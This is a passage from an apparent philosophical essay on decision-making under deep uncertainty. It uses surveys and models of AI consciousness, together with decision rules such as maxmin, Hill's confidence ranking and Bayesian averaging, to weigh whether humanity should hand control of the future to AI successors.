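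That 39 per cent is a share of people, while the 90 per cent in Caviola and Saad's survey is a median probability, so the two figures need not conflict. Someone who gives conscious AI a probability of 0.45 might well leave the box for future systems empty. So might someone with no opinion, since the question offered no agnostic option. A confidence ranking needs each person's probability, which a yes-or-no question does not measure.

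### A model that starts from theories

Polls record people's conclusions but usually not their reasons. Shiller, Duffy and colleagues (2026) try to work from the reasons in *Initial results of the Digital Consciousness Model*. Their model contains 13 "stances", some scientific theories of consciousness and others looser ideas about what indicates it. Under one stance, for example, the evidence for consciousness is resemblance to living organisms, and under another it is complex internal processing. Sixteen experts estimated how likely it was that the leading language models of 2024 had various properties from a list of 206. For each stance, the model starts with a probability of one sixth that the system is conscious, then updates it by Bayes' rule according to how strongly each property counts for or against consciousness under that stance.

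The median results ranged from 0.02 to 0.57, depending on the stance. Thirteen experts also rated how plausible the stances were, and the average weighted by their ratings was 0.08. Shiller and colleagues do not endorse 0.08 as the probability that the language models were conscious, because it depends heavily on the starting probability of one sixth. They have more trust in the direction and strength of the evidence, which they estimate was 0.43 times as likely if the models were conscious as if they were not. If that ratio held for any starting probability, someone who started at one half would end at 0.30, and only someone who started above about 0.61 would end above 0.4.

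Comparisons between systems are also more informative than the absolute figures. By the same method, chickens score 0.49 and ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, scores 0.006. Humans score only 0.85, because the model uses only the listed properties and leaves out whatever else people know about their own consciousness.

A decision maker could rank the stances by plausibility and add them to the set one at a time, as Roussos and colleagues do with hurricane models. An insurer can score hurricane models against past storms, but the stances can't be scored this way because no machine is known to be conscious. The ranking would therefore depend on experts' ratings, and the 13 experts differed considerably.

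### How good an AI-run future would be

Caviola and Saad asked participants whether the welfare of digital minds would be positive or negative overall ten years after the first one appeared, assuming it was a machine-learning system created by 2040. The median answer was slightly positive, but 20 per cent of those who answered expected a negative balance. These answers concern how digital minds would feel rather than whether they would use the future well. Dreksler and colleagues came closer to the second question by asking whether AI systems with subjective experience would behave more morally towards humanity. They found no consensus among either researchers or the public, and nearly half of the researchers thought such systems would be more dangerous to humanity than systems without subjective experience.

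A decision maker who wants numbers on the value of the whole future has to turn to individual authors. In *Better Futures*, the philosopher William MacAskill (2025) puts humanity's chance of avoiding a near-total loss of value this century at more than 80 per cent. But he expects that a surviving civilisation would achieve less than 10 per cent of the value of the best feasible futures, because those futures are a narrow target that people are unlikely to aim at. He and his co-author Fin Moorhouse allow that a society run by AI systems might reach the target if the systems converged on the right moral view and acted on it.

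The blogger Bentham's Bulldog is more optimistic about AI. *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs* (2026), a guest post for the research group Forethought, argues that people should eventually hand most high-stakes decisions to AIs that revise their values through moral reflection. The author guesses that such AIs would probably bring about an optimal world if there are objective moral truths, and a good compromise among reasonable moral views if there are not. Without a handover, the author expects an "unguided" world that follows no particular moral view. In the author's view, the compromise would have less than a tenth of the value of the optimal world, and the unguided world less than a tenth of the value of the compromise.

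These figures would change the threshold of 0.4, which depends on human control being worth 40 and worthwhile successors 100. In the table, the best future is worth 100 and worthless successors are worth 0, as before. For human control, the table uses MacAskill's figures, taking them as 80 and 10 per cent, and the upper limits of Bentham's Bulldog's guesses.

| Source of the values | Human control | Worthwhile successors | *p* needed for a handover |
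|---|---|---|---|
| The handover example | 40 | 100 | 0.4 |
| MacAskill, if successors reach the best future | 8 | 100 | 0.08 |
| MacAskill, if they do no better than surviving humans | 8 | 10 | 0.8 |
| Bentham's Bulldog, with objective moral truths | 1 | 100 | 0.01 |
| Bentham's Bulldog, without them | 1 | 10 | 0.1 |

If the threshold were 0.01, even a maxmin chooser whose set included *p* = 0.02 would hand over control. If it were 0.8, the best estimate of 0.7 would not be enough. Disagreement about the value of the two futures can therefore matter more than disagreement about consciousness, but there is far less evidence about their value. One author calls the figures guesses, and the other offers them as an illustration close to his own views. Both give reasons, but a ranking should assign their numbers low confidence.

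Better evidence could come from testing some of the conditions that Bentham's Bulldog would require AIs to meet before handing them control. Philosophers could judge whether the AIs reason about ethics better than the best humans do, and people could first let the AIs make lower-stakes decisions, such as how to run a company. A survey on the value of AI-run futures would need careful wording. MacAskill points out that a future could be wonderful compared with the present and still fall far short of what is possible, so a respondent might call a future "valuable" while expecting it to achieve 1 per cent of its potential.

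### A ranking built from one survey

The answers that AI researchers gave about 2100 are a convenient place to start. Suppose for now that any conscious successors would also have good aims, so that each researcher's answer is a value of *p*. A ranking then takes four steps:

1. Take the median answer, 0.70, as the best estimate. By coincidence, this is also the best estimate in the handover example.
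2. Add answers outwards from the median, taking equal numbers from above and below. Once the set includes half of the 265 answers, it runs from 0.30 to 0.95, which is close to the example's middle set of 0.3 to 0.9.
3. Continue until the set includes every answer. The published summary omits the highest and lowest answers, but with so many respondents the widest set presumably runs from about 0 to about 1.
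4. Find the point at which the lower end of the set falls to 0.4. If the answers between 0.30 and 0.70 are evenly spread, this happens when the set includes about 38 per cent of the researchers.

The decision maker could therefore accept the 1 per cent trial only by using a set that leaves out more than 60 per cent of the researchers. By the same estimate, about three researchers in ten put the probability at 0.4 or lower, so this result does not depend on a fringe view.

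The result also depends on the wording of the question. Dreksler and colleagues separately asked how likely it was that no AI system would ever have subjective experience. Subtracting each answer from 100 per cent gives the respondent's probability that one eventually will.

| Group and question | Lower quartile | Median | Upper quartile | Position of 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers, by 2034 | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.60 | Above the median |
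| Researchers, by 2100 | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.95 | Between lower quartile and median |
| Researchers, ever | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.99 | Below the lower quartile |
| Public, by 2100 | 0.24 | 0.60 | 0.95 | Between lower quartile and median |
| Public, ever | 0.30 | 0.75 | 0.97 | Between lower quartile and median |

Suppose the decision maker uses the middle half of the researchers' answers for small decisions. The 1 per cent trial is then worth 39.9 if the question is about 2100 and 40.1 if it has no date, so the decision maker refuses it in the first case and accepts it in the second. Someone who averaged the answers would be less sensitive to the wording, because the averages, 0.61 and 0.71, both favour even the full handover.

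Neither question matches *p* exactly. A conscious AI system could exist somewhere even if the successors that took over were not conscious, which makes the survey figures too high as estimates of *p*. But some respondents may have allowed for the chance that a catastrophe or a ban would prevent anyone from building conscious AI, as several of Caviola and Saad's participants did. That makes the figures too low, because *p* assumes that the successors exist.

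The assumption about good aims makes a larger difference. Let *v* be the probability that conscious successors would have aims that make their future valuable, so that *p* is the probability of consciousness multiplied by *v*. No survey has measured *v*. At the median answer for 2100, *p* exceeds 0.4 only if *v* is above 0.57. At the lower quartile for the question with no date, *v* must be above 0.8, and at the lower quartile for 2100, no value of *v* is high enough.

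This ranking measures how far apart the researchers' answers are, not how confident they are in them. A group could agree on 0.7 while each member considered it little more than a guess. When Dreksler and colleagues asked respondents how confident they were in their forecasts, the median researcher chose 51 on a scale from 0 to 100. *AI and Consciousness* (2026) argues that science cannot currently determine whether AI systems can have subjective experience, since it has not settled even some human cases, such as patients with disorders of consciousness. If that is right, the evidence has little weight in Keynes's sense, and even a narrow range of answers would deserve only low confidence.

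### Rare views and poorly supported ones

Building the sets outwards from the median treats the least common views as the least credible, which they may not be. The physicist Roger Penrose holds that ordinary computation is not enough for consciousness, which he thinks requires quantum processes in microtubules, tiny structures inside cells. *Emergent Language as an Approach to Conscious AI* (2026) lists this among the negative positions on AI consciousness. If Penrose is right, successors that run on ordinary computers have no chance of being worthwhile. This is a minority view, but it proposes a mechanism that scientists can investigate, and its rank should depend on how well the evidence supports that mechanism. Someone who gave the same answer out of dislike for machines would add no evidence for it.

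The Digital Consciousness Model contains a clearer example, in which two stances give the language models of 2024 a 0.02 probability of being conscious. One stance is based on broad similarities with living organisms, and the other on electromagnetic fields that play a part in thinking. Experts gave the biological stance about three times as much weight, and Shiller and colleagues describe electromagnetic field theories as speculative and highly controversial. A decision maker who rejected the field theories would still have to include 0.02 because of the biological stance. Refuting a weak argument for an extreme prior doesn't remove the prior, so a ranking should place each probability according to the best argument for it.

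Experts may also reject a view without having considered the case for it. Caviola and Saad asked how likely it was that a computer system with no subjective experience could have welfare, meaning that things could go better or worse for it in a way that matters morally. The median answer was 10 per cent. But many participants said they had hardly thought about the question, and those who rejected the idea said little about the arguments for it, such as the argument that having desires is enough for welfare. If those arguments are sound, some unconscious successors might have lives that matter, and the definition of "worthwhile" would be too narrow. Caviola and Saad suggest showing experts the arguments and asking how convincing they are. This would help to distinguish views that experts have examined and found weak from views they have not examined.

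### Agreement that comes from a shared assumption

Many of Caviola and Saad's participants thought digital minds were possible because they linked subjective experience to how a system is organised and what its parts do, rather than what it is made of. This view is close to functionalism about consciousness. In the 2020 PhilPapers survey, functionalism was the most popular option among philosophers of mind, but only about 36 per cent of them accepted or leaned towards it.

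Suppose a group of experts would put *p* at 0.9 if functionalism is true and at 0.05 if it is false. If they all take functionalism for granted, they all report 0.9, and the ranking built from their answers is extremely narrow. Yet their agreement is no evidence for functionalism. A decision maker who gives functionalism a probability of 0.5 should put *p* at 0.475, and one who gives it less than about 0.41 should put *p* below 0.4. It would be better to ask the experts for both conditional probabilities and rank the views about functionalism separately.

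Studies can share an assumption too. According to *The state of AI consciousness research*, a review of empirical work, researchers in the field assume that they can use methods from cognitive science to narrow down the answers without first solving the hard problem of consciousness. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* summarises the neuroscientist Anil Seth's argument that reproducing the functions associated with consciousness would not by itself establish that a system has experiences. Someone who agrees with Seth could accept every result in such studies and still doubt that AI systems are conscious. The Digital Consciousness Model has a related problem because it treats many of its 206 properties as independent evidence when they may have a common cause. Shiller and colleagues compare this to Wittgenstein's example of a man who checks a newspaper story by buying a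 second copy of the paper.

Estimates also depend on which experts are asked. When Caviola and Saad asked about the chance of digital minds by 2040, the median was about 50 per cent among researchers who study digital minds, 35 per cent among philosophers and other academics, and 15 per cent among professional forecasters, although there were only seven forecasters. Most participants had some connection to communities that take digital minds seriously, such as effective altruism or AI safety. These communities may amplify their members' opinions, or people may become more concerned because they have thought about the arguments. Only the second explanation would justify giving the specialists' estimates more confidence, and the survey cannot show which is correct.

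### From today's systems to distant successors

Some of the most precise figures concern systems that nobody is proposing as successors. The PhilPapers question was about the AI of 2020, and the Digital Consciousness Model's result of 0.08 is for the language models of 2024, not the reasoning models that followed. The researchers surveyed by Dreksler and colleagues did not extend their doubts about existing systems to all later ones, since their median estimate rose from 1 per cent for 2024 to 70 per cent for 2100.

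Successors might also be a different kind of system from language models. Caviola and Saad's participants thought brain simulations were the kind of computer system most likely to be capable of subjective experience. But they gave a median probability of 50 per cent that the first digital mind would come from machine learning, and only 15 per cent that it would be a brain simulation. An estimate for language models may therefore be of little use in judging a successor that copies the workings of a human brain, and anyone ranking these views would have to specify which kind of successor each estimate covers.

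Some of the evidence about present systems will stay relevant. Doubts based on language models' lack of control over bodies could disappear once similar systems operated robots, but doubts based on their not being alive would remain however capable they became. As AI improves, stances that emphasise complex processing or goal-directed action may therefore give higher probabilities, while the biological stance stays near 0.02. The range of credible values for *p* would then widen, even though people knew far more about the machines.

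## Has the choice of what to admit only been moved?

Hill's confidence rule may have moved the problem of extreme priors without solving it. If a government used maxmin to decide on a handover to AI successors, supporters and opponents would dispute whether the credal set should include *p* = 0.02. With Hill's rule, they would dispute which set it belongs in and which decisions call for that set.

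### Four choices instead of one

Maxmin requires one choice of this kind, the credal set. The confidence rule requires four: the outermost set, the order in which priors enter the ranking, the measure of stakes, and the cautiousness coefficient *D*, which assigns a set to each level of stakes. In each row of the table, changing one of these choices reverses the decision while the other three stay the same.

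| Choice | Decision | One setting | Another setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outermost set | Full handover, if worthwhile successors are worth 200 | Begins at 0.02: worth 4, refuse | Begins at 0.25: worth 50, accept |
| Order of the priors | Handover of 50 per cent | Middle set begins at 0.3: worth 35, refuse | Middle set begins at 0.45: worth 42.5, accept |
| Measure of stakes | 1 per cent trial, with the full handover also on offer | Trial's own worst outcome: worth 40.1, accept | Worst outcome on the menu: worth 39.62, refuse |
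| Cautiousness coefficient | Full handover | Wide set: worth 2, refuse | Narrow set: worth 50, accept |

The first row needs a higher value for worthwhile successors than the original 100. The outermost set has to contain the middle one, which begins at 0.3, so it can't begin above 0.3. At a value of 100, the full handover could therefore be worth at most 30 on the outermost set.

The last row is the most serious problem. It describes the disagreement between the regulator and the enthusiast, who share a ranking but differ in caution. If *D* is a matter of taste, neither has made a mistake. Someone who wants a particular verdict can now get it through four choices instead of one, and some of those choices look like technical details.

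Roussos discusses a similar complaint, that the approach has too many ways to adjust a person's attitude to uncertainty. The decision rule is another. Suppose one person applies maxmin to the narrow set, while another uses the wide set but gives its lowest and highest expected utilities equal weight. Both value the full handover at 50. Hill regards these as different attitudes, since the first person is willing to base a big decision on fragile beliefs and the second is less concerned with the worst case. The two would value some other options differently. An option that has a utility of 100 if the successors are worthless, and 0 otherwise, is worth 20 to the first person and 50 to the second. But Roussos admits not knowing how to find which *D*, combined with maxmin, would match a given degree of pessimism in the decision rule.

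### Confidence in the ranking itself

The objection also leads to a regress. If poor evidence is a reason not to trust a single prior, it is also a reason not to trust a single ranking of priors. An adviser who puts *p* = 0.3 in the middle set may be unsure that it belongs there. To represent that doubt, they would need a ranking of rankings, and perhaps a further ranking to represent their doubt about that one.

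Suppose the decision maker stops at the second level, admits several rankings and applies maxmin across them. If one fringe ranking puts *p* = 0.02 in its narrow set, the 1 per cent trial is worth 39.62 and the decision maker refuses it. One extreme ranking can now determine the choice, as one extreme prior could before.

The second level can depend on the stakes too. The decision maker could rely only on the most trusted rankings for small decisions and admit more as the stakes rise. For any given stakes, they would collect every prior in the sets that the admitted rankings assign to those stakes. These collections are nested, because higher stakes bring in more rankings and larger sets from each. Once the averages of their priors are added, the collections form an ordinary confidence ranking, so a second level changes the ranking but not the kind of rule. The same holds for a third level.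 However, the combined ranking depends on how cautious the decision maker is at each level, so it no longer represents belief alone.

This shows that the regress is formally harmless, but people still have to start from some judgement that they do not derive from another. So does anyone who names a single prior. Weighting experts by their past accuracy does not avoid this either. Roussos points out that policy makers who weight experts this way need a scoring rule, and that specialists disagree about which is best, so the policy makers face a second disagreement among experts before they can resolve the first.

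Cattaneo, in *Unreliable Probabilities and Statistical Learning*, objects that Gärdenfors and Sahlin's numerical measure of reliability has no clear interpretation or mathematical form. A confidence ranking is less vulnerable to this objection because nobody has to say what a reliability of 0.5 means, but its users still have to say what makes one prior more credible than another.

### Who should make each choice

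Hill can reply that the choices now fall to the people who ought to make them, since experts supply the ranking and policy makers or other representatives of society set *D*. By contrast, members of the United Nations climate convention, which aims to prevent "dangerous" human interference with the climate, ask scientists which concentrations of greenhouse gases would be dangerous. In *A Small Chance of Disaster*, the moral philosopher John Broome (2013) objects that this is not the scientists' business, because the answer depends on how bad the possible outcomes are and how much it is worth giving up to avoid them. Asking AI researchers whether a handover would be safe enough would be a similar mistake.

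The reply works less well for the handover than for the climate, because the experts do not agree on how to rank the probabilities. Some find *p* = 0.3 more credible than 0.7, and others the reverse. Someone has to merge their rankings. With ninety-nine advisers and one equally confident outlier, switching between the average and the maximum moves the group's best estimate across 0.4. The evidence does not determine which method to use, and it is unclear whether the experts or the policy makers should choose.

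Experts on consciousness also cannot supply all of *p*, because successors are worthwhile only if their aims make the future valuable. An adviser who reports a single figure has already taken a view about which aims those are. It would be better to ask advisers what the successors would probably do and let society judge how good that would be. But society may also be uncertain about value, and Broome (2012), in *Climate Matters*, thinks expected value theory can rarely help with that kind of uncertainty. Most theories of value do not share a common unit, so averaging across them would be like averaging a distance and a speed.

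It is even less clear who has the right to set *D*. An insurer can consult its shareholders, who chose to invest and can sell. A handover would affect people in every country and people not yet born, and no company or government obviously has the authority to decide how much confidence those people would require.

In the original example this matters less than it seems to, because the middle and wide sets both lead to refusal. Only someone who claimed the right to use the narrow set could approve the full handover. A government cannot claim that right if it demands more than the narrow set before it licenses a nuclear reactor and accepts that losing the human future would be at least as bad as a reactor accident, because *D* never assigns a smaller set to higher stakes. Existing practice thus limits *D* even where nobody has clear authority to choose it, but decisions about reactors do not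 limit which opinions about AI belong in a credal set.

### Asking for an order, and finding the disagreement

Another reply is that experts have to provide less for a ranking than for its rivals, because Hill's model uses only the order of the priors. But an order alone doesn't settle any of the decisions. Suppose every adviser agrees that values of *p* become steadily less credible below 0.7. Whether to accept the 1 per cent trial still depends on whether the set for small decisions stops above 0.4. The policy maker has to supply that cut-off, even if the experts don't. Hill's urn scale would let the policy maker express it, for example as the confidence appropriate after ten draws, but it gives no reason to choose ten draws over six.

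A stronger reply is that disagreements become easier to locate. Four people might face three offers. The first is the usual 1 per cent trial, in which the decision maker gains 0.6 or loses 0.4. The second is a trial with a gain of 0.7 or a loss of 0.3, so it is favourable if *p* exceeds 0.3. The third is the full handover.

| Person | Usual trial | Better trial | Full handover |
|---|---|---|---|
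| Has the example's ranking and *D* | Accept | Accept | Refuse |
| Has the same *D*, but a narrow set that begins at 0.35 | Refuse | Accept | Refuse |
| Has the example's ranking, but always uses the wide set | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse |
| Has the example's ranking, but always uses the narrow set | Accept | Accept | Accept |

Three of the four refuse the full handover, so they seem to agree if we look only at that decision. But their other answers show that the second person doubts that *p* exceeds 0.4 even for small decisions, so modest new evidence might persuade that person to accept the usual trial. The third person shares the first one's view of the evidence and disagrees only about how cautious to be. A debate about machine consciousness would therefore be useful to the second person but mostly irrelevant to the third.

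People may not answer so neatly in practice. Someone who objects to AI successors on principle could refuse all three offers whatever they thought of *p*. Once the first and third people know that they disagree about caution, no further fact can settle the matter.

### Averaging the priors into one

A Bayesian would avoid most of these choices by giving every prior a weight and averaging them into a single one. With a weight of 0.01 on *p* = 0.02 and the rest on 0.7, the average is 0.6932, and the full handover is worth about 69.3 instead of 70. The extreme prior would reverse the decision only if its weight were above 0.44. Even a prior on which the successors are certain to be worthless would need a weight above about 0.43, whereas under maxmin that prior blocks the handover as soon as the decision maker admits it.

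Elga's argument for sharp probabilities supports this approach. It rests on the claim that a rational person would never decline both of two bets that together guarantee a gain. The confidence rule meets this requirement at low stakes. Suppose one bet wins $15 if the successors are worthwhile and loses $10 if they are not, and the other has the opposite payoffs. The first has an expected gain of at least $2.50 on the narrow set, so the decision maker accepts it. But if the stakes of both bets rise enough to require the wide set, someone who judges each bet alone declines both. Looking ahead to the second bet would avoid losing the guaranteed gain, and Chandler argues in *Subjective Probabilities Need Not Be Sharp* that Elga establishes less than he claims.

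Elga also considers keeping a range of probabilities but betting on its midpoint. For the wide set the midpoint is 0.5, which makes the handover worth 50. Elga objects that someone who thinks the evidence is too poor to justify an exact probability should think the same about exact betting odds. In a later correction, Elga accepts Moss's proof that followers of the midpoint rule can bet in ways that match no single prior, and concludes that the rule is even harder to defend.

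Even if Elga is right that a rational person has a single prior, his argument does not determine which one. He allows that two rational people might have different priors on the same evidence, so one could put *p* at 0.7 and the other at 0.3, and they would disagree about the handover. Equal weights do not settle the matter, because the result depends on what is weighted equally. If every value of *p* from 0 to 1 is equally likely, the average is 0.5 and handing over is better. If the decision maker instead spreads their opinion evenly over the chance of consciousness and over the chance of good aims, and treats the two as independent, the average for *p* is 0.25 and keeping control is better. The choice of what to admit has been replaced by a choice of weights, which can affect the decision just as much.

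Broome accepts that people may lack firm probabilities, but says they should do their best with the ones they have. *Valuing Policies in Response to Climate Change* (Broome, 2012) adds that the axioms of expected utility theory also apply where there are no objective probabilities. The theory can also support caution, because an unlikely outcome can dominate the calculation if it is bad enough. Few houses burn down, but buying a fire extinguisher can still be sensible. With the average of 0.6932, the decision maker would keep control if a future with worthless successors had a utility below about −96, rather than 0.

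On this approach, people who want more caution have to argue that the outcome would be that bad. Broome warns that this is harder than it looks. Many people think that adding people to the world is neither good nor bad in itself, and on that view it is not obvious why an empty future would be a disaster. That view would also remove much of the reason for creating worthwhile successors.

The main objection to averaging is that it hides how thin the evidence is. Suppose all one hundred advisers on one panel put *p* at 0.7. On a second panel of the same size, seventy are certain the successors would be worthwhile and thirty are certain they would not. Both panels average 0.7, so the handover is worth 70 in each case. A policy maker who receives only the average would not learn that thirty advisers on the second panel expect the human future to be lost. Heal and Millner (2015) therefore favour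 methods for climate policy that use probabilities of different quality without combining them into a summary distribution.

In *Representing credal imprecision*, Lassiter (2020) replies that a single probability function can represent thin evidence if it has more than one level. In this hierarchical model, a person spreads probability over the possible values of an unknown rate, such as a drug's cure rate. Suppose one person's opinion carries as much weight as having seen 7 cures in 10 cases, and another's as much as 700 in 1,000. Both give the next patient a 0.7 probability of recovery. After ten failures in a row, the first person's probability drops to 0.35 and the second's only to about 0.69. The model also allows people to learn from a starting point of ignorance. Lassiter says sets of priors do not allow this under standard assumptions about updating.

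The difference between these two people can affect whether they wait, but not what they choose if they must decide now, because expected utility uses only the 0.7. Suppose a decision maker gives a weight of three quarters to *p* = 0.9 and one quarter to *p* = 0.1, which also averages 0.7. Handing over at once is worth 70. If research could first reveal which value is right, they would hand over in the first case and keep control in the second, and the plan would be worth 77.5. Someone who gave all the weight to 0.7 would gain nothing from the research. Averaging can therefore justify delay when the evidence is thin, but only if waiting would improve the evidence. If no experiment could settle whether machines are conscious, a Bayesian with this average would hand over immediately.

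### Caution at the highest stakes

A defender of Hill's maxim may see nothing wrong with the extreme prior's influence on the full handover. The maxim is meant to make people more careful when more is at stake, and few decisions could have higher stakes than irreversibly handing over the human future. It would be hard to say when poorly supported fears should ever count if they didn't count in that decision.

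The economist Martin Weitzman reached a similar principle in work on climate change, where nobody knows how quickly probabilities fall towards zero as outcomes get worse. *A Precautionary Tale of Uncertain Tail Fattening* (Weitzman 2012) argues that the worse the possible damage, the more a decision maker should consider that these probabilities may fall slowly. Broome thinks Weitzman goes too far in placing no limit on how bad a catastrophe could be, since humans are a finite species on a finite planet. Even with a limit, the principle would require more caution about a handover than about a trial.

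The defence is convincing in the original example, partly because the handover loses on the middle set too, so the extreme prior does not decide the matter. Refusing also guarantees the decision maker 40, which means they give up a possible improvement but keep an acceptable future.

The defence becomes harder to accept as refusing the handover means giving up more. Suppose worthwhile successors would be worth 1,900. The handover is then worth 1,330 by the best estimate and 570 on the middle set, but only 38 on the wide set, so the decision maker keeps control, which is worth 40. Only values of *p* below about 0.021 favour this choice. By the best estimate, the decision maker gives up an expected gain of 1,290 to avoid an expected loss of 2 under the view with the least support. In this case, a fringe view does decide the matter alone. A defender could insist that an irreversible choice justifies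 giving up even this much, or could start the wide set at 0.03 and approve the handover, but the second response reopens the argument about which priors to admit.
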